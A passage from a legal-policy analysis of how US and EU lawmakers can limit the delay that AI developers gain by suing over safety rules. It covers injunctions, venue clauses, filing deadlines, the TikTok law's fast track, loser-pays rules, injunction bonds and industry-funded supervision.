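The best compromise is to stagger when the duties take effect. A duty to report incidents or publish an existing safety policy costs little, so it can start within weeks without giving a company much of a case for irreparable harm. Outside testing needs more notice because developers have to find testers and plan releases around them. A regulator can also be lenient about honest mistakes in the first year, as California's climate regulator offered to be for emissions reports.

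### Penalties that build up during the case

If a company faces no penalty for breaking a rule while its lawsuit runs, it can sue, ignore the rule and comply only if it loses. A statute can discourage this by charging a company that disobeys and then loses daily penalties, with interest, from the date the rule took effect. The FCC's fines do not work this way.

The Constitution limits the penalties a legislature can impose on companies that challenge a rule. In *Ex parte Young* (1908) the Supreme Court held that a state may not set penalties so severe that companies dare not go to court. In 1920 it protected a company from penalties that had built up during a reasonable challenge, when the company could not get a ruling without first breaking the rule. Companies can now sue more safely before a rule is enforced, so moderate penalties should be easier to defend. Courts have not settled whether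 a state can punish conduct that took place under an injunction that a higher court later reversed. A drafter can provide for such penalties but should not count on collecting them.

Penalties need to suit the size of the companies. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue.

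### The EU rule on suspension

Under Article 278 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, challenging a measure in court does not suspend it. A judge may suspend the measure if the challenger has a plausible case and needs urgent relief, and if the balance of interests favours suspension. Filing a suit in the United States does not suspend a rule either, so the practical difference is that EU judges are reluctant to treat financial loss as irreparable.

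Companies have a stronger case for suspending a rule that would make them publish secrets, because publication can't be undone. In September 2023 an EU judge suspended Amazon's duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of the advertisements on its site. The vice-president of the Court of Justice overturned the suspension six months later, in March 2024. He accepted that publishing the archive would probably do Amazon serious and irreparable harm before a final judgment, but he gave more weight to the public interest behind the law.

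A state cannot make federal judges follow this rule, because they apply their own standards for injunctions. But it can show them what harm to the public they should weigh before blocking a law, which the FDA failed to do for its cigarette warnings. An AI law's findings could state what the public would lose each month without the law, such as how many models would be released untested.

### Who a court block protects after *Trump v. CASA*

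*Trump v. CASA*, which limited injunctions to what the plaintiffs need, arose from President Trump's order on birthright citizenship. Several judges had blocked that order for everyone in the country before the justices ruled, by six votes to three, on 27 June 2025. Four routes to a wider block remain:

- **Class actions:** a judge can protect a whole class of people. One in New Hampshire did so for children affected by the citizenship order within two weeks.
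- **Associations:** a trade group can win an order for all its members. The order against SB 261 covered the members of the groups that sued, as Farella Braun + Martel's *Ninth Circuit Grants Motion To Enjoin Enforcement of SB 261 Pending Appeal* explains.
- **The APA:** courts can still postpone or cancel a federal rule for everyone, unless the Supreme Court accepts the government's pending request to stop them.
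- **State plaintiffs:** a state can argue that only a broad order would fully protect it.

Two of these are of little use against a state AI law. The federal APA does not apply to state rules, and judges usually expect a class to have about forty members, which is more than the number of frontier developers. A developer that wants protection during the case must therefore sue or belong to an association that does. If xAI won an injunction against SB 53, California could go on enforcing the law against OpenAI and Google. They would still benefit from a favorable precedent, but another company's injunction would no longer protect them.

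A state can lose this advantage through its own choices. After the order against SB 261, California's climate regulator announced that it would not enforce the January deadline against anyone. Colorado's agreement with xAI is worded so loosely that some lawyers think it protects every company. A state's lawyers should ask for orders that name the companies they cover.

### Telling prudent drafting from surrender

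A rule can be safe from lawsuits because it requires nothing that companies object to. Nobody has sued over SB 53, which might mean that California drafted it well or that it burdens developers very little. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn that a badly designed statute may create a precedent that makes better ones harder to defend, so drafters have reason to avoid a bad loss. But drafters who give way to every threat of a lawsuit never learn which duties a court would have upheld.

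A change to the rule is prudent if it answers an objection that a judge would probably accept and still makes the company do or reveal something it otherwise would not. Removing the duty because companies dislike it is giving in to them.

| Change to a draft AI rule | Legal objection it answers | What the public loses | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for test results instead of the company's opinion of the danger | Compelled speech | Little, if outside experts can read the results | Prudent |
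| Write the power to halt a release into the statute | No statutory authority | Some speed in passing the law | Prudent |
| Let companies remove trade secrets from published reports | Taking of property | Some detail, though the regulator can see the full version | Prudent if the regulator checks the removals |
| Start every duty two years later | Irreparable harm, in part | Two years of protection | Mostly surrender |
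| Make outside testing voluntary | None in particular | The main protection | Surrender |

Drafters can apply this test by writing down, for each concession, the legal ground it answers and a case in which that ground succeeded. Objections about cost alone will usually fail the test. A company can cite cost to show irreparable harm, but cost does not make a duty unlawful if the statute clearly requires it. Drafters can then keep one or two duties that a court might strike down, as long as the rest of the rule can stand without them.

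## Fixing in advance which court hears the case and how fast

A company gains most from suing when it can pick a court likely to block the rule and the case takes years. Congress can limit both advantages, usually in one statutory clause that names the court and sets a deadline for suing. Dimenstein and colleagues found that where challengers have had a choice, many have moved from the D.C. Circuit to the Fifth Circuit.

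### One named court, a lottery or a special court

Under the Clean Air Act, only the D.C. Circuit can hear a challenge to a "nationally applicable" rule, while challenges to local or regional decisions usually go to the appeals court for that region. Challengers have 60 days to sue. The original limit, in 1970, was 30 days, according to the Environmental Law Reporter (1980). A company that misses the deadline generally cannot challenge the rule later, when the government enforces it.

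A single court gives one answer for the whole country, but the Clean Air Act sets no deadline for the judges. The D.C. Circuit took about two years to uphold the 2012 mercury rule, and it never decided whether the Clean Power Plan was lawful.

Other statutes let challengers file in any of several appeals courts. The Congressional Research Service's *Multidistrict and Multicircuit Litigation* explains that if petitions reach two or more courts within ten days, a panel of judges picks one of those courts at random. Before Congress created this lottery in 1988, the case went to the court that received the first petition, so lawyers raced to file first.

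Each court gets one entry in the draw, however many petitions it has received. The Judicial Panel on Multidistrict Litigation's *Multi Circuit Petition Report* (2026) lists nine petitions in seven circuits for the first lottery, over an order on natural gas sales. The Fifth Circuit had received three of them but had the same chance of being drawn as each of the other six.

If all the petitions come from a rule's opponents, they can file only in courts they like, and the lottery will pick one of those courts. For the lottery to be fair, people who think an AI rule is too weak would need to file too, in other circuits. A lottery also does not prevent a court from blocking a rule before the draw. In November 2021 the federal workplace safety agency ordered large employers to have their staff vaccinated against Covid or tested weekly. Challengers filed 34 petitions, which covered all twelve regional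 circuits, according to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog. The Sixth Circuit won the draw, but by then the Fifth Circuit had already suspended the rule. The Sixth Circuit lifted the suspension a month later, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule again in January 2022.

Congress went furthest in 1942, when it let a federal administrator cap prices to stop wartime inflation. A seller who objected to a price had 60 days to protest to the administrator. If the administrator refused to change it, the seller had 30 days to go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court of existing federal judges chosen by the Chief Justice. Only that court and the Supreme Court could decide whether a price regulation was valid. The special court could not suspend a regulation while it considered the case. If it cancelled one, the cancellation took effect only after the Supreme Court had finished with the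 case.

The US Supreme Court's *Yakus v. United States* (1944) explains why. Congress knew how long companies had dragged out disputes over utility prices, and it feared suits in 85 district courts and then in eleven appeals courts. The defendants, meat sellers convicted by a jury of selling beef above the legal maximum price, complained that they could not argue at trial that the maximum was unlawful. The Court upheld the convictions six to three, noting that the sellers had never used the protest procedure and that nothing in the Act forced them to sell beef at a loss. The majority thought 60 days was long enough to file a protest, and cited earlier cases that had accepted ten or twenty.

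Under such a system a developer would gain nothing from delay, because no court could block the rule during the case. But the justices relied heavily on the wartime emergency. A peacetime law that barred courts from ever blocking a rule during a case would invite a constitutional challenge, especially from a company with a free-speech claim. The single court and the short deadline are safer to copy. Congress kept the special court long after the war, and it heard its last case in 1961, according to the Federal Judicial Center's *Emergency Court of Appeals, 1942-1962*.

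### The TikTok law: 268 days from signature to final ruling

In April 2024 Congress required ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting services. The US Congress' *Public Law 118–50* (2024) gave the D.C. Circuit exclusive power to hear challenges to the law or to any "action, finding, or determination" under it. Challengers had 165 days to contest the law itself and 90 days to contest a later decision.

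| Date | Event | Days since signature |
|---|---|---|
| 24 April 2024 | President Biden signs the law | 0 |
| 7 May 2024 | TikTok and ByteDance sue in the D.C. Circuit | 13 |
| 6 December 2024 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the law | 226 |
| 13 December 2024 | The D.C. Circuit refuses to delay it | 233 |
| 10 January 2025 | The Supreme Court hears argument | 261 |
| 17 January 2025 | The Supreme Court upholds the law | 268 |
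| 19 January 2025 | The ban takes effect | 270 |

The clause saved time by skipping the trial court, which the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of TikTok* (2024) described as unusual for a challenge to a statute. The report predicted that disputes about the procedure would cause delay, but they did not, and no court blocked the law. Congress set no deadline for the ruling, but it had fixed the date of the ban, and both sides asked the D.C. Circuit to decide by 6 December so that the losing side could go to the Supreme Court before the ban took effect.

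The government then chose not to enforce the law. TikTok shut down for American users on the evening of 18 January and began restoring service the next day. On 20 January President Trump ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law for 75 days. The Congressional Research Service's *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025) points out that the law allowed one extension of up to 90 days, if the president certified to Congress that a sale was well advanced. Trump made no such claim in his order. Courts have sometimes reviewed broad refusals to enforce a law, but someone injured by the refusal has to sue first.

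Trump renewed the order repeatedly. The parties agreed on a sale in December 2025, and it closed in January 2026. Techdirt argued in *TikTok Deal Done And It’s Somehow The Shittiest Possible Outcome* (2025) that the deal made the original concerns about the app worse. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just below the 20 percent stake at which the law treats an app as foreign-owned. By July 2026 government lawyers had decided that federal officials could use TikTok again, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026).

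The ban took effect on time, but the government did not enforce it for the year it took to close a sale. The courts caused none of that delay. The same thing could happen to an AI law that only the attorney general can enforce. Congress could reduce the risk by letting states enforce it too.

### Other fast tracks

Congress has written similar clauses for other laws that it expected opponents to challenge. The usual version sends the case to three trial judges, with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court. The table shows the time from the day the president signed each law to the Supreme Court's ruling.

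| Law | Where challengers had to sue | Days | Did the law apply during the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deficit-cutting law, 1985 | Trial court in Washington | 207 | Yes |
| Communications Decency Act, 1996 | Any suitable federal trial court | 504 | No, a judge blocked part of it within a week |
| Campaign finance law, 2002 | Trial court in Washington | 623 | Yes, from November 2002 |
| TikTok law, 2024 | D.C. Circuit | 268 | It was not yet due to start |

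The Communications Decency Act made it a crime to send minors "indecent" material online. Its fast-track clause did not name a court, so civil liberties groups sued in Philadelphia and other challengers sued in New York. The Supreme Court struck down the main provisions in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997). The court block was long, but it delayed only provisions that proved unconstitutional, and the fast track also spared website owners years of uncertainty.

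The 2002 campaign finance law required judges to expedite the case "to the greatest possible extent", but the three trial judges still took thirteen months and wrote more than 1,600 pages. The Supreme Court upheld most of the law in *McConnell v. FEC* in December 2003. A general instruction to hurry evidently has less effect than a fixed date by which everyone needs an answer. A case can move faster without skipping the trial court. The 1985 law's review clause, now in the US Code's *2 U.S.C. § 922 Judicial Review* (2023), names the trial court in Washington and is headed "Expedited review".

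European judges can speed up a case without a special statute. Under the EU General Court's expedited procedure, a party that asks for a quick ruling normally accepts shorter written arguments and relies more on the hearing. ByteDance used this procedure to challenge its designation by the European Commission as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, which puts extra duties on the largest platforms. It sued in November 2023. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the designation, so the duties applied from March, and ByteDance lost the case in July, eight months after suing. Amazon's ordinary case against its designation under the Digital Services Act took 28 months. ByteDance wanted a quick ruling because it had to comply in the meantime, but a developer would not want one if a court had already blocked the rule it was challenging.

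### What a shorter case does to the developer's calculation

The earlier example of an outside-testing rule assumed a cost of $25 million a month, a legal bill of $5 million and a 20 percent chance of a twelve-month block, which made the expected gain from suing $55 million. If the case moves fast enough to limit the block to four months (T = 4), the gain falls to $15 million:

0.2 × 4 × $25 million − $5 million = $15 million

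The lawsuit is still profitable, but it now needs a 5 percent chance of a block to break even, up from under 2 percent. With T = 4, the expected gain is $5 million if the chance of a block is 10 percent and zero if it is 5 percent, so a fast track works best if the named court is also less likely to grant a block. Challenging the cheaper disclosure rule, at $2 million a month, was already slightly unprofitable, and the expected loss grows from $0.2 million to $3.4 million.

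Limiting a block to four months is an ambitious target. Judging by xAI's contested requests for injunctions, a block would typically begin one to two months after the company sues. To end it four months later, the courts would have to finish the whole case in about six months. The TikTok case took a little over eight months from filing, and the 1985 case took nearly seven. If a case took as long as TikTok's, a six-month block would be more realistic, and the gain from suing would then be $25 million.

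A quick case can also help the developer. If Congress gives a regulator the power to halt a release, the same clause could give the company a hearing within days. That would have helped Anthropic when it had to withdraw two models in June 2026.

### Rulings that have opened gaps

Five recent Supreme Court decisions make some existing venue clauses and time limits easier to get around. Each interprets the wording of a statute, so Congress can avoid the problem in a new law by choosing different words.

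In *Corner Post* (2024), a North Dakota truck stop that opened in 2018 challenged a 2011 rule on debit-card fees. The Supreme Court allowed the suit by six votes to three, which lets a new company challenge an old rule despite the default six-year limit. The Congressional Research Service (2024) notes that the decision interprets the general statute of limitations and does not change special deadlines such as the Clean Air Act's 60 days.

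*FDA v. R.J. Reynolds Vapor* (2025) makes it easier to choose a court. Any person "adversely affected" by the FDA's refusal to allow a new tobacco product can sue in the D.C. Circuit or in their home circuit. R.J. Reynolds is based in North Carolina, so it could have sued alone only in the D.C. Circuit or the Fourth Circuit. Both had already ruled for the FDA in similar cases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Supreme Court Decisions Related to E-Cigarette Regulation* (2025). The company instead joined with retailers based in the Fifth Circuit and sued there.

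Bloomberg Law's *Justices Side With E-Cigarette Makers in FDA Venue Dispute* (2025) reports that the government called this "remarkable" forum shopping, but the justices held by seven votes to two that the retailers could sue. They did not decide whether a manufacturer from elsewhere may join such a suit and sent that question back to the Fifth Circuit, according to Mealey's *Supreme Court Says E-Cig Sellers Can Challenge FDA* (2025). If an AI law used similar wording, any Texas business that used a model might be able to challenge an order against the model's developer. xAI already has a sister company in Texas, X Corp., which offers Grok on its social network.

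*EPA v. Calumet* and *Oklahoma v. EPA*, both decided on 18 June 2025, concern how the Clean Air Act assigns national and local cases to different courts. In *Calumet*, the EPA had bundled 105 refusals to exempt small refineries from a fuel rule and called the result a national action. The justices treated each refusal as a separate local decision despite the bundling. A local decision can still belong in the D.C. Circuit if a nationwide finding was the main reason for it and the EPA has formally said so. The refinery refusals met this test because the EPA had applied the same reasoning to all of them.

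The EPA's rejections of 21 states' smog plans depended mostly on facts about each state, so regional courts could hear the challenges. Those cases had already shrunk the EPA's ozone plan before the Supreme Court suspended it in *Ohio v. EPA*. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Clarifies Who Can Hear Challenges to Clean Air Act Actions* (2025) predicts that arguments over venue will continue, because judges now have to work out which of an agency's reasons mattered most. If an AI law used the Clean Air Act's wording, an order against one company's model would be a local decision, so the developer could probably argue that the case belonged in its home circuit.

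*McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025) weakens deadlines for challenging agency interpretations. The Hobbs Act gives appeals courts exclusive power to "determine the validity" of most FCC orders, and challengers must sue within 60 days (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Leveling—or Blowing Up—the Hobbs Act Playing Field?*, 2025). Many courts had assumed that an FCC interpretation bound everyone once the 60 days had passed. By six votes to three, the justices held that trial judges in enforcement cases must interpret the statute for themselves, giving the agency's view "appropriate respect" (SCOTUSblog's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates, Inc. v. McKesson Corporation*). A company can now let the deadline pass and argue that the agency misread the law when someone sues it. The majority distinguished statutes like the Clean Air Act, which expressly bar such late challenges.

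| Ruling | What a challenger can now do | Wording for an AI statute that would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| *Corner Post* | Sue years later through a newly founded company | The 60 days run from the rule's publication |
| *R.J. Reynolds Vapor* | Add a local customer or retailer to reach a preferred court | All challenges go to one court, whoever brings them |
| *Calumet* and *Oklahoma* | Argue that a decision about one company or state is local | The named court hears challenges to every action under the Act |
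| *McLaughlin* | Miss the deadline and attack the rule in an enforcement case | No court may review the rule's validity in an enforcement case if the defendant could have challenged it earlier |

The TikTok law already had wording like that in the second and third rows. It was less clear about enforcement cases. If the government had sued an app store in a trial court and the store had argued that the law was unconstitutional, the D.C. Circuit would apparently have had to decide that argument, but Congress provided no way to send it there.

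### Judge-shopping: a policy without force

In some federal districts, a suit filed in a particular town goes almost automatically to one or two judges. In March 2024 the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, announced a policy of assigning judges at random from across the district when a suit seeks to block a state or federal law or policy. Republican senators objected, and within days the Conference described the policy as guidance. A statute lets each district court divide its own cases, and the Northern District of Texas, which includes Fort Worth, declined to change its practice.

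Senate Democrats introduced a bill that year to require random assignment, and Republicans introduced a rival bill mainly to limit how far one judge's injunction could reach. Both lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025. In April 2025 the House passed the No Rogue Rulings Act, which would also limit injunctions and send some suits by groups of states to three-judge panels. It stalled in the Senate, and the Supreme Court imposed a similar limit in *Trump v. CASA* that June.

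Assigning judges at random would help less than its supporters suggest, because the same appeals court would still review the case. In the credit-card late-fee case, the Fort Worth judge wanted to transfer it to Washington, and the Fifth Circuit stopped him. A statute that names the court would keep challengers from choosing either the judge or the appeals court.

### What a state can and cannot fix

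A state legislature cannot decide which federal court hears a constitutional challenge to its law, or how quickly. Congress controls the jurisdiction of the lower federal courts, and a company with a First Amendment claim can file directly in one of them. California could require challenges based on state law to start in a particular state court, but xAI could still have brought its speech claim against the training-data law in federal court.

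The choice of court matters less for a state regulator than for a federal agency, because companies generally have to sue a state's officials in that state. Appeals over SB 53 would go to the Ninth Circuit, over the RAISE Act to the Second, and over Illinois's SB 315 to the Seventh. A trade association with an address in Fort Worth could not easily move any of them to Texas. Within California, though, a company can often choose between federal districts.

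A state has more influence over speed than over which court hears the case. Federal rules allow a judge to combine the preliminary injunction hearing with the trial, and the state's lawyers can ask for this so that one appeal settles the case. The appeal in California's dispute with xAI, by contrast, concerns only the preliminary injunction. Combining the two is riskier if the state still needs time to collect evidence.

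Congress could also decide how federal courts hear challenges to state laws, which the states cannot do themselves. From 1910 to 1976, a federal court could block a state law as unconstitutional only if three judges heard the case, and their decision could be appealed directly to the Supreme Court. Congress ended the system largely because it burdened the courts. A version limited to state laws on frontier AI would produce few cases. The AI bills that would leave state laws in force would be an obvious place to add it.

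### Objections

Judges who hurry may decide on too little evidence. Appeals courts hear no witnesses and have very limited means of finding facts. The Supreme Court acknowledged this difficulty in 1980, when it interpreted the Clean Air Act as sending many more cases to appeals courts. In the TikTok case, the justices ruled a week after the hearing, and Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the result, called his conclusions "tentative". The government had also filed classified evidence that TikTok's lawyers could not see, although the justices did not rely on it.

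This objection is strong for statutes but weak for agency rules, because an agency has already compiled the record that judges will review, so starting in an appeals court loses little. It is better to have three trial judges hear a challenge to a statute, as in 1996, when the court in Philadelphia heard witnesses and ruled four months after the Communications Decency Act became law. The two sides in that case had agreed on most of the facts beforehand. Agreement would be harder to reach in a case about an AI law if the two sides disputed how dangerous the models were, but the judges could at least hear experts from both.

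A single court can also make a mistake that binds everyone. Disagreement between courts helps the Supreme Court see which questions are difficult. In 2025 the justices unanimously rejected most of a Fifth Circuit ruling on flavoured vaping products that most other circuits had disagreed with. If the Fifth Circuit had been the only court hearing such cases, the mistake would have been harder to notice.

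When any court can cancel a federal rule nationwide, one court's mistake can end a rule that other courts have upheld. The Labor Department's fiduciary rule won in three trial courts but was struck down when one appeals court rejected it. The most hostile court often decides the outcome unless the Supreme Court steps in. If lawmakers name the court in advance, challengers at least cannot choose one after the rule comes out. The choice of court is still political, since presidents of one party may have appointed most of its judges, and the judges may have changed by the time a case arrives. Lawmakers who cannot agree on a court could use the lottery instead. For a challenge to a statute, the best protection against a bad ruling is a direct appeal that the Supreme Court has to decide.

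Short deadlines are hardest on small firms. A frontier developer has lawyers who read a new rule the day it comes out, but a start-up that adapts someone else's model may not hear of the rule for months, and a company founded after the deadline cannot sue in time. The 1942 price law partly addressed this, as the Clean Air Act does now, by letting someone who misses the 60 days sue on grounds that arise later. An AI statute could go further and let a new company ask the regulator to change the rule, then challenge a refusal in the named court. The rule would stay in force in the meantime, so a large developer would gain little by setting up a new company to use this route.

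## Making the loser pay, and funding the regulator's defence

A company that challenges a rule and loses usually pays only its own lawyers. Legislatures could make it pay the government's lawyers as well, but the extra bill would scare off smaller challengers while being too small to deter a frontier developer. Requiring a company to put up money before a court blocks a rule would have more effect. Governments can also find better ways to fund their own defence.

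### Who pays now

Under the "American Rule", each side in a US court case pays its own lawyers, whoever wins, unless a statute provides otherwise. Two federal statutes allow people who win against a government to recover their legal fees.

Under the Equal Access to Justice Act of 1980, a challenger that wins a suit against a federal agency can recover its legal fees unless the government's position was "substantially justified". The Act caps the hourly rate at $125, adjusted for inflation, and excludes businesses with a net worth above $7 million or more than 500 employees. A frontier developer that defeated a federal AI rule would therefore almost always pay its own lawyers. A small trade association might qualify even if its members are too large, because some appeals courts consider only the association's own size.

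Section 1988, which Congress passed in 1976, covers constitutional suits against state officials. It doesn't limit the size of the company that can collect, so X Corp. could collect $345,576 from California over the state's content moderation law. The text lets a judge award fees to either side, but the Supreme Court has held that a winning defendant can normally collect only if the suit was frivolous or groundless. The judge in xAI's training-data case thought the company might well win, so California could not expect to recover its legal costs from xAI even if the law survives.

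### Retreating after an injunction

In *Lackey v. Stinnie* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court made it cheaper for a state to abandon a law while it is being challenged in court. Virginia used to suspend the driving licences of people who had not paid court fines. Several drivers sued, and in December 2018 a judge granted them a preliminary injunction, finding that they would probably win. The legislature repealed the law in April 2020, before any trial. The drivers then asked the state to pay their lawyers.

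The justices refused by seven votes to two. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a party has "prevailed" only when a court conclusively decides a claim in its favour and grants lasting relief. A preliminary injunction is only a prediction of who will win, and a later repeal does not turn that prediction into a decision. All eleven appeals courts that had considered the question had ruled that at least some preliminary injunctions were enough.

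Justice Jackson warned in dissent that governments would repeal laws to avoid paying their challengers' legal fees. The official whom the drivers sued had urged lawmakers to repeal the law partly because this would end the case, "relieving the Department from continuing to incur costly legal fees". The majority called the danger speculative and pointed out that a repeal does not end a claim for damages. A damages claim will rarely help a company challenging a state AI law, because states are generally immune from damages in federal court.

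A state that loses the first round of an AI case can now repeal the law and owe the company nothing. If California had repealed its content moderation reports after losing to X Corp. on appeal in 2024, instead of settling, it would probably have saved the $345,576. (Colorado, which replaced its AI Act before any judge had ruled on xAI's claims, would probably have owed nothing under the older law either.)

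A large state will not drop a law it believes in to save up to about $1 million. A state may stop defending a doubtful law for that reason, which is often a good result because lawmakers can then pass a sounder version sooner. The people who lose most are challengers whose lawyers, unlike a developer's, depend on fee awards to stay in business. Law360's *Is The 'Prevailing Party' Over For Civil Rights Attys?* quotes a civil-rights lawyer who now has to work out how to "keep the lights on" when choosing cases.

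### Two arbitrations that Philip Morris lost

Outside American courts, a losing company more often has to pay the winner's legal costs. Investment treaties let foreign companies claim compensation from a government before an arbitration tribunal, and Philip Morris used two such treaties to challenge tobacco laws in Uruguay and Australia. Uruguay had limited each cigarette brand to a single version and required warnings covering 80 percent of the front and back of the pack. Australia had required plain packaging, without logos or brand colours.

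| | Uruguay | Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Philip Morris filed its claim | February 2010 | November 2011 |
| The tribunal rejected it | July 2016 | December 2015 |
| What the government spent | US$10.3 million | Almost A$24 million, not counting most internal costs |
| What Philip Morris had to repay | US$7 million, plus all the tribunal's own fees | About half |

Philip Morris spent $16.9 million of its own on the Uruguay case. It was seeking $25 million in damages, according to TriplePundit's *Uruguay wins lawsuit vs Philip Morris tough tobacco rules* (2016), so the two sides together spent more than the amount in dispute. Including the repayment, the case cost Philip Morris about $25 million, well under a day's revenue. Spending that much makes more sense if the company also hoped to discourage other countries from adopting similar rules. Sydney Business Insights' *a half-burnt cigarette*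 reports that the Australian case frightened some governments out of copying plain packaging.

Australia recovered only half its costs even though the tribunal found that Philip Morris had abused its rights. The company had moved ownership of its Australian business to Hong Kong, mainly to gain the protection of a treaty, when it could already foresee the dispute. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Final Award Regarding Costs*, the tribunal reduced the repayment because Australia had also argued that the investment had never been lawfully admitted. That argument took up much of the hearing and failed. Under a loser-pays rule, a government can therefore recover less if it adds a weak argument to a strong one.

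Philip Morris also complained that Australia's costs were excessive for a team made up mainly of public servants. It argued that Canada had never claimed more than US$4.5 million in such a case, and the United States never more than US$3 million. The tribunal accepted Australia's costs, partly because the country had never fought an investment arbitration before and had to develop the expertise from scratch, according to the McCabe Centre's *Philip Morris ordered to pay Australia for costs*.

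Philip Morris sued Australia even though the arbitration rules already presumed that the loser would pay. Such rules may have led other companies to drop claims, but nobody can tell how many.

### When the regulator loses

A loser-pays rule can also work against the regulator. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) fined Pfizer and Flynn Pharma over the supply of an epilepsy drug. A specialist tribunal cancelled part of the decision and ordered the CMA to pay some of the companies' costs. The Court of Appeal reversed the costs order, reasoning that a public body doing its job should not normally have to pay the other side's costs.

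In *Competition and Markets Authority v Flynn Pharma Ltd and another* (2022), the UK Supreme Court unanimously restored the costs order and held that public bodies have no general protection from costs. A court should consider whether the risk of paying would have a "chilling effect" on a regulator, but the answer depends on the regulator. Such an effect was unlikely for the CMA, because it can in effect deduct these costs from the fines it collects. The judges also thought it right that a regulator should face some financial discipline when its decisions turn out to be unfounded.

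By that reasoning, a new AI regulator with a small budget and no income from fines would have a better claim to protection. Without it, a two-way rule would hurt the government more than the company. A $3 million bill is about 3.5 percent of the Maryland attorney general's yearly budget but less than half an hour of Anthropic's revenue.

### What a loser-pays rule would change

In the earlier example of an outside-testing rule, the developer expected to gain $55 million by suing. Suppose a developer that fails to get a block must also pay the state's legal bill of $3 million. It has an 80 percent chance of failing, so its expected gain falls by $2.4 million:

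0.2 × 12 × $25 million − $5 million − 0.8 × $3 million = $52.6 million

The state's legal bill would have to reach about $69 million to make the suit unprofitable, and no judge would accept a bill that size as reasonable. Making the loser pay has more effect on the suit against the $2-million-a-month disclosure rule, where it raises the company's expected loss from $0.2 million to $2.6 million.

A start-up would react very differently. If the testing rule cost it $150,000 a month and it could find lawyers for $200,000, it would expect to gain $160,000 from suing. With a loser-pays rule, it would expect to lose more than $2.2 million, and losing the case might bankrupt it.

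The rule would also deter groups that sue on principle and gain no money by winning, including some that sue to make rules stronger. The health groups that sued the FDA in 2016 to speed up its cigarette warnings would have risked paying the agency's costs.

England reduces this problem in environmental cases by capping what a losing challenger pays, normally at £5,000 for an individual and £10,000 for an organization. An American legislature could instead limit a loser-pays rule to companies above a certain revenue, such as the $500 million that SB 53 uses to define a large developer. The legislature would also have to make members pay when their trade association loses, or developers would sue through an association with few assets.

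### What the Constitution allows

The First Amendment right to petition the government includes the right to sue, so a government can punish someone for suing only if the suit is a sham. Under a 1993 Supreme Court test, the suit must be objectively baseless, meaning that no reasonable person could expect to win it, and the person must have brought it to use the legal process itself as a weapon. The suits over cigarette warnings would not qualify as shams, since several judges agreed with the companies, and neither would xAI's training-data case.

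An ordinary fee rule does not count as punishment in this sense. In 2002 the Supreme Court limited the labour regulator's power to penalize an employer for an unsuccessful suit against unions, but said it was not questioning statutes that merely make a losing plaintiff pay fees. A fee rule that treated both sides alike would therefore probably survive a legal challenge.

A one-sided fee rule would probably not survive in court. In 2021 Texas made people who sued to stop its abortion laws, and their lawyers, liable for the government's fees if they lost, with no way to collect if they won. California copied the idea in 2022 for challenges to its gun laws. That December a federal judge, Roger Benitez, blocked the California rule, which the state's attorney general had declined to defend. Benitez held that it punished people for asking courts to protect their constitutional rights and conflicted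 with section 1988.

Section 1988 limits any state's fee rule, even a fair one. A developer with a free-speech claim can sue in federal court, where that federal statute determines who pays the legal fees, and only Congress could change that.

### Bonds

A judge who grants a preliminary injunction is supposed to make the challenger post a bond, which compensates the restrained parties if the injunction turns out to be wrong. In suits against governments, judges often set a token amount or none. A government loses little money when a court blocks its rule, and the public, which bears most of the harm, is not a party to the case. In March 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to ask for bonds whenever someone sought an injunction against them, but judges still decide the amount.

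Congress could make bonds far more useful in an AI statute by requiring a developer that asks a court to block a rule to post a bond equal to the compliance costs it would avoid while the rule is blocked. The developer would get the money back if the rule proved unlawful and forfeit it if the rule proved lawful. Unlike a fee rule, this would charge a company only for delaying a lawful rule. The telephone incumbents, for example, would have paid for their 28-month block of the FCC's price rules.

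If half of all blocked rules later proved lawful, such a bond would cut the expected gain in the testing example from $55 million to $25 million. The table compares the bond with other measures.

| Measure | Expected gain from suing | Chance of a block needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| None | $55 million | 1.7 percent |
| Loser pays the state's $3 million | $52.6 million | 2.6 percent |
| Bond | $25 million | 3.3 percent |
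| Case fast enough to limit the block to four months | $15 million | 5 percent |
| Four-month limit and bond | $5 million | 10 percent |

The two sides would argue over the size of the bond, because the developer knows its costs and the regulator does not. But a company that had just told the judge that compliance would be ruinous would struggle to justify asking for a small bond. Judges would need the power to waive the bond for small firms and for groups with nothing to gain financially. Even so, challengers facing a very large bond in a free-speech case could object that the government had made it too dangerous to go to court, an objection the Supreme Court accepted in *Ex parte Young*.

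Judges may not need a new law to require such a bond when they postpone a federal rule. The Administrative Procedure Act already lets them postpone rules "on such conditions as may be required". A state legislature has less power to require bonds, because federal rules govern injunctions in federal court. Collecting a forfeited bond also would not make up for missing tests of models that the developer released while the rule was blocked.

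### Charging the companies for supervision

A levy on the industry can pay for a regulator's work without a yearly fight over its budget. The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, requires the largest platforms and search engines to pay for their own supervision. Each company's fee depends on its number of users in the EU and cannot exceed 0.05 percent of its worldwide net income (European Commission, 2023). The European Commission can use the money only for supervision.

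The Commission charged €58.2 million in fees in 2024 to cover the following year (Euronews, 2025). It spent only €42.56 million of that in 2025, on the equivalent of about 138 full-time staff, equipment and outside help (European Commission, *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council*, 2026). It had recruited people later than planned. In August 2026, the Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines (Peers, *Digital Services Act*, 2026). That makes OpenAI subject to the fee, although the money pays for work under the Digital Services Act and not the AI Act.

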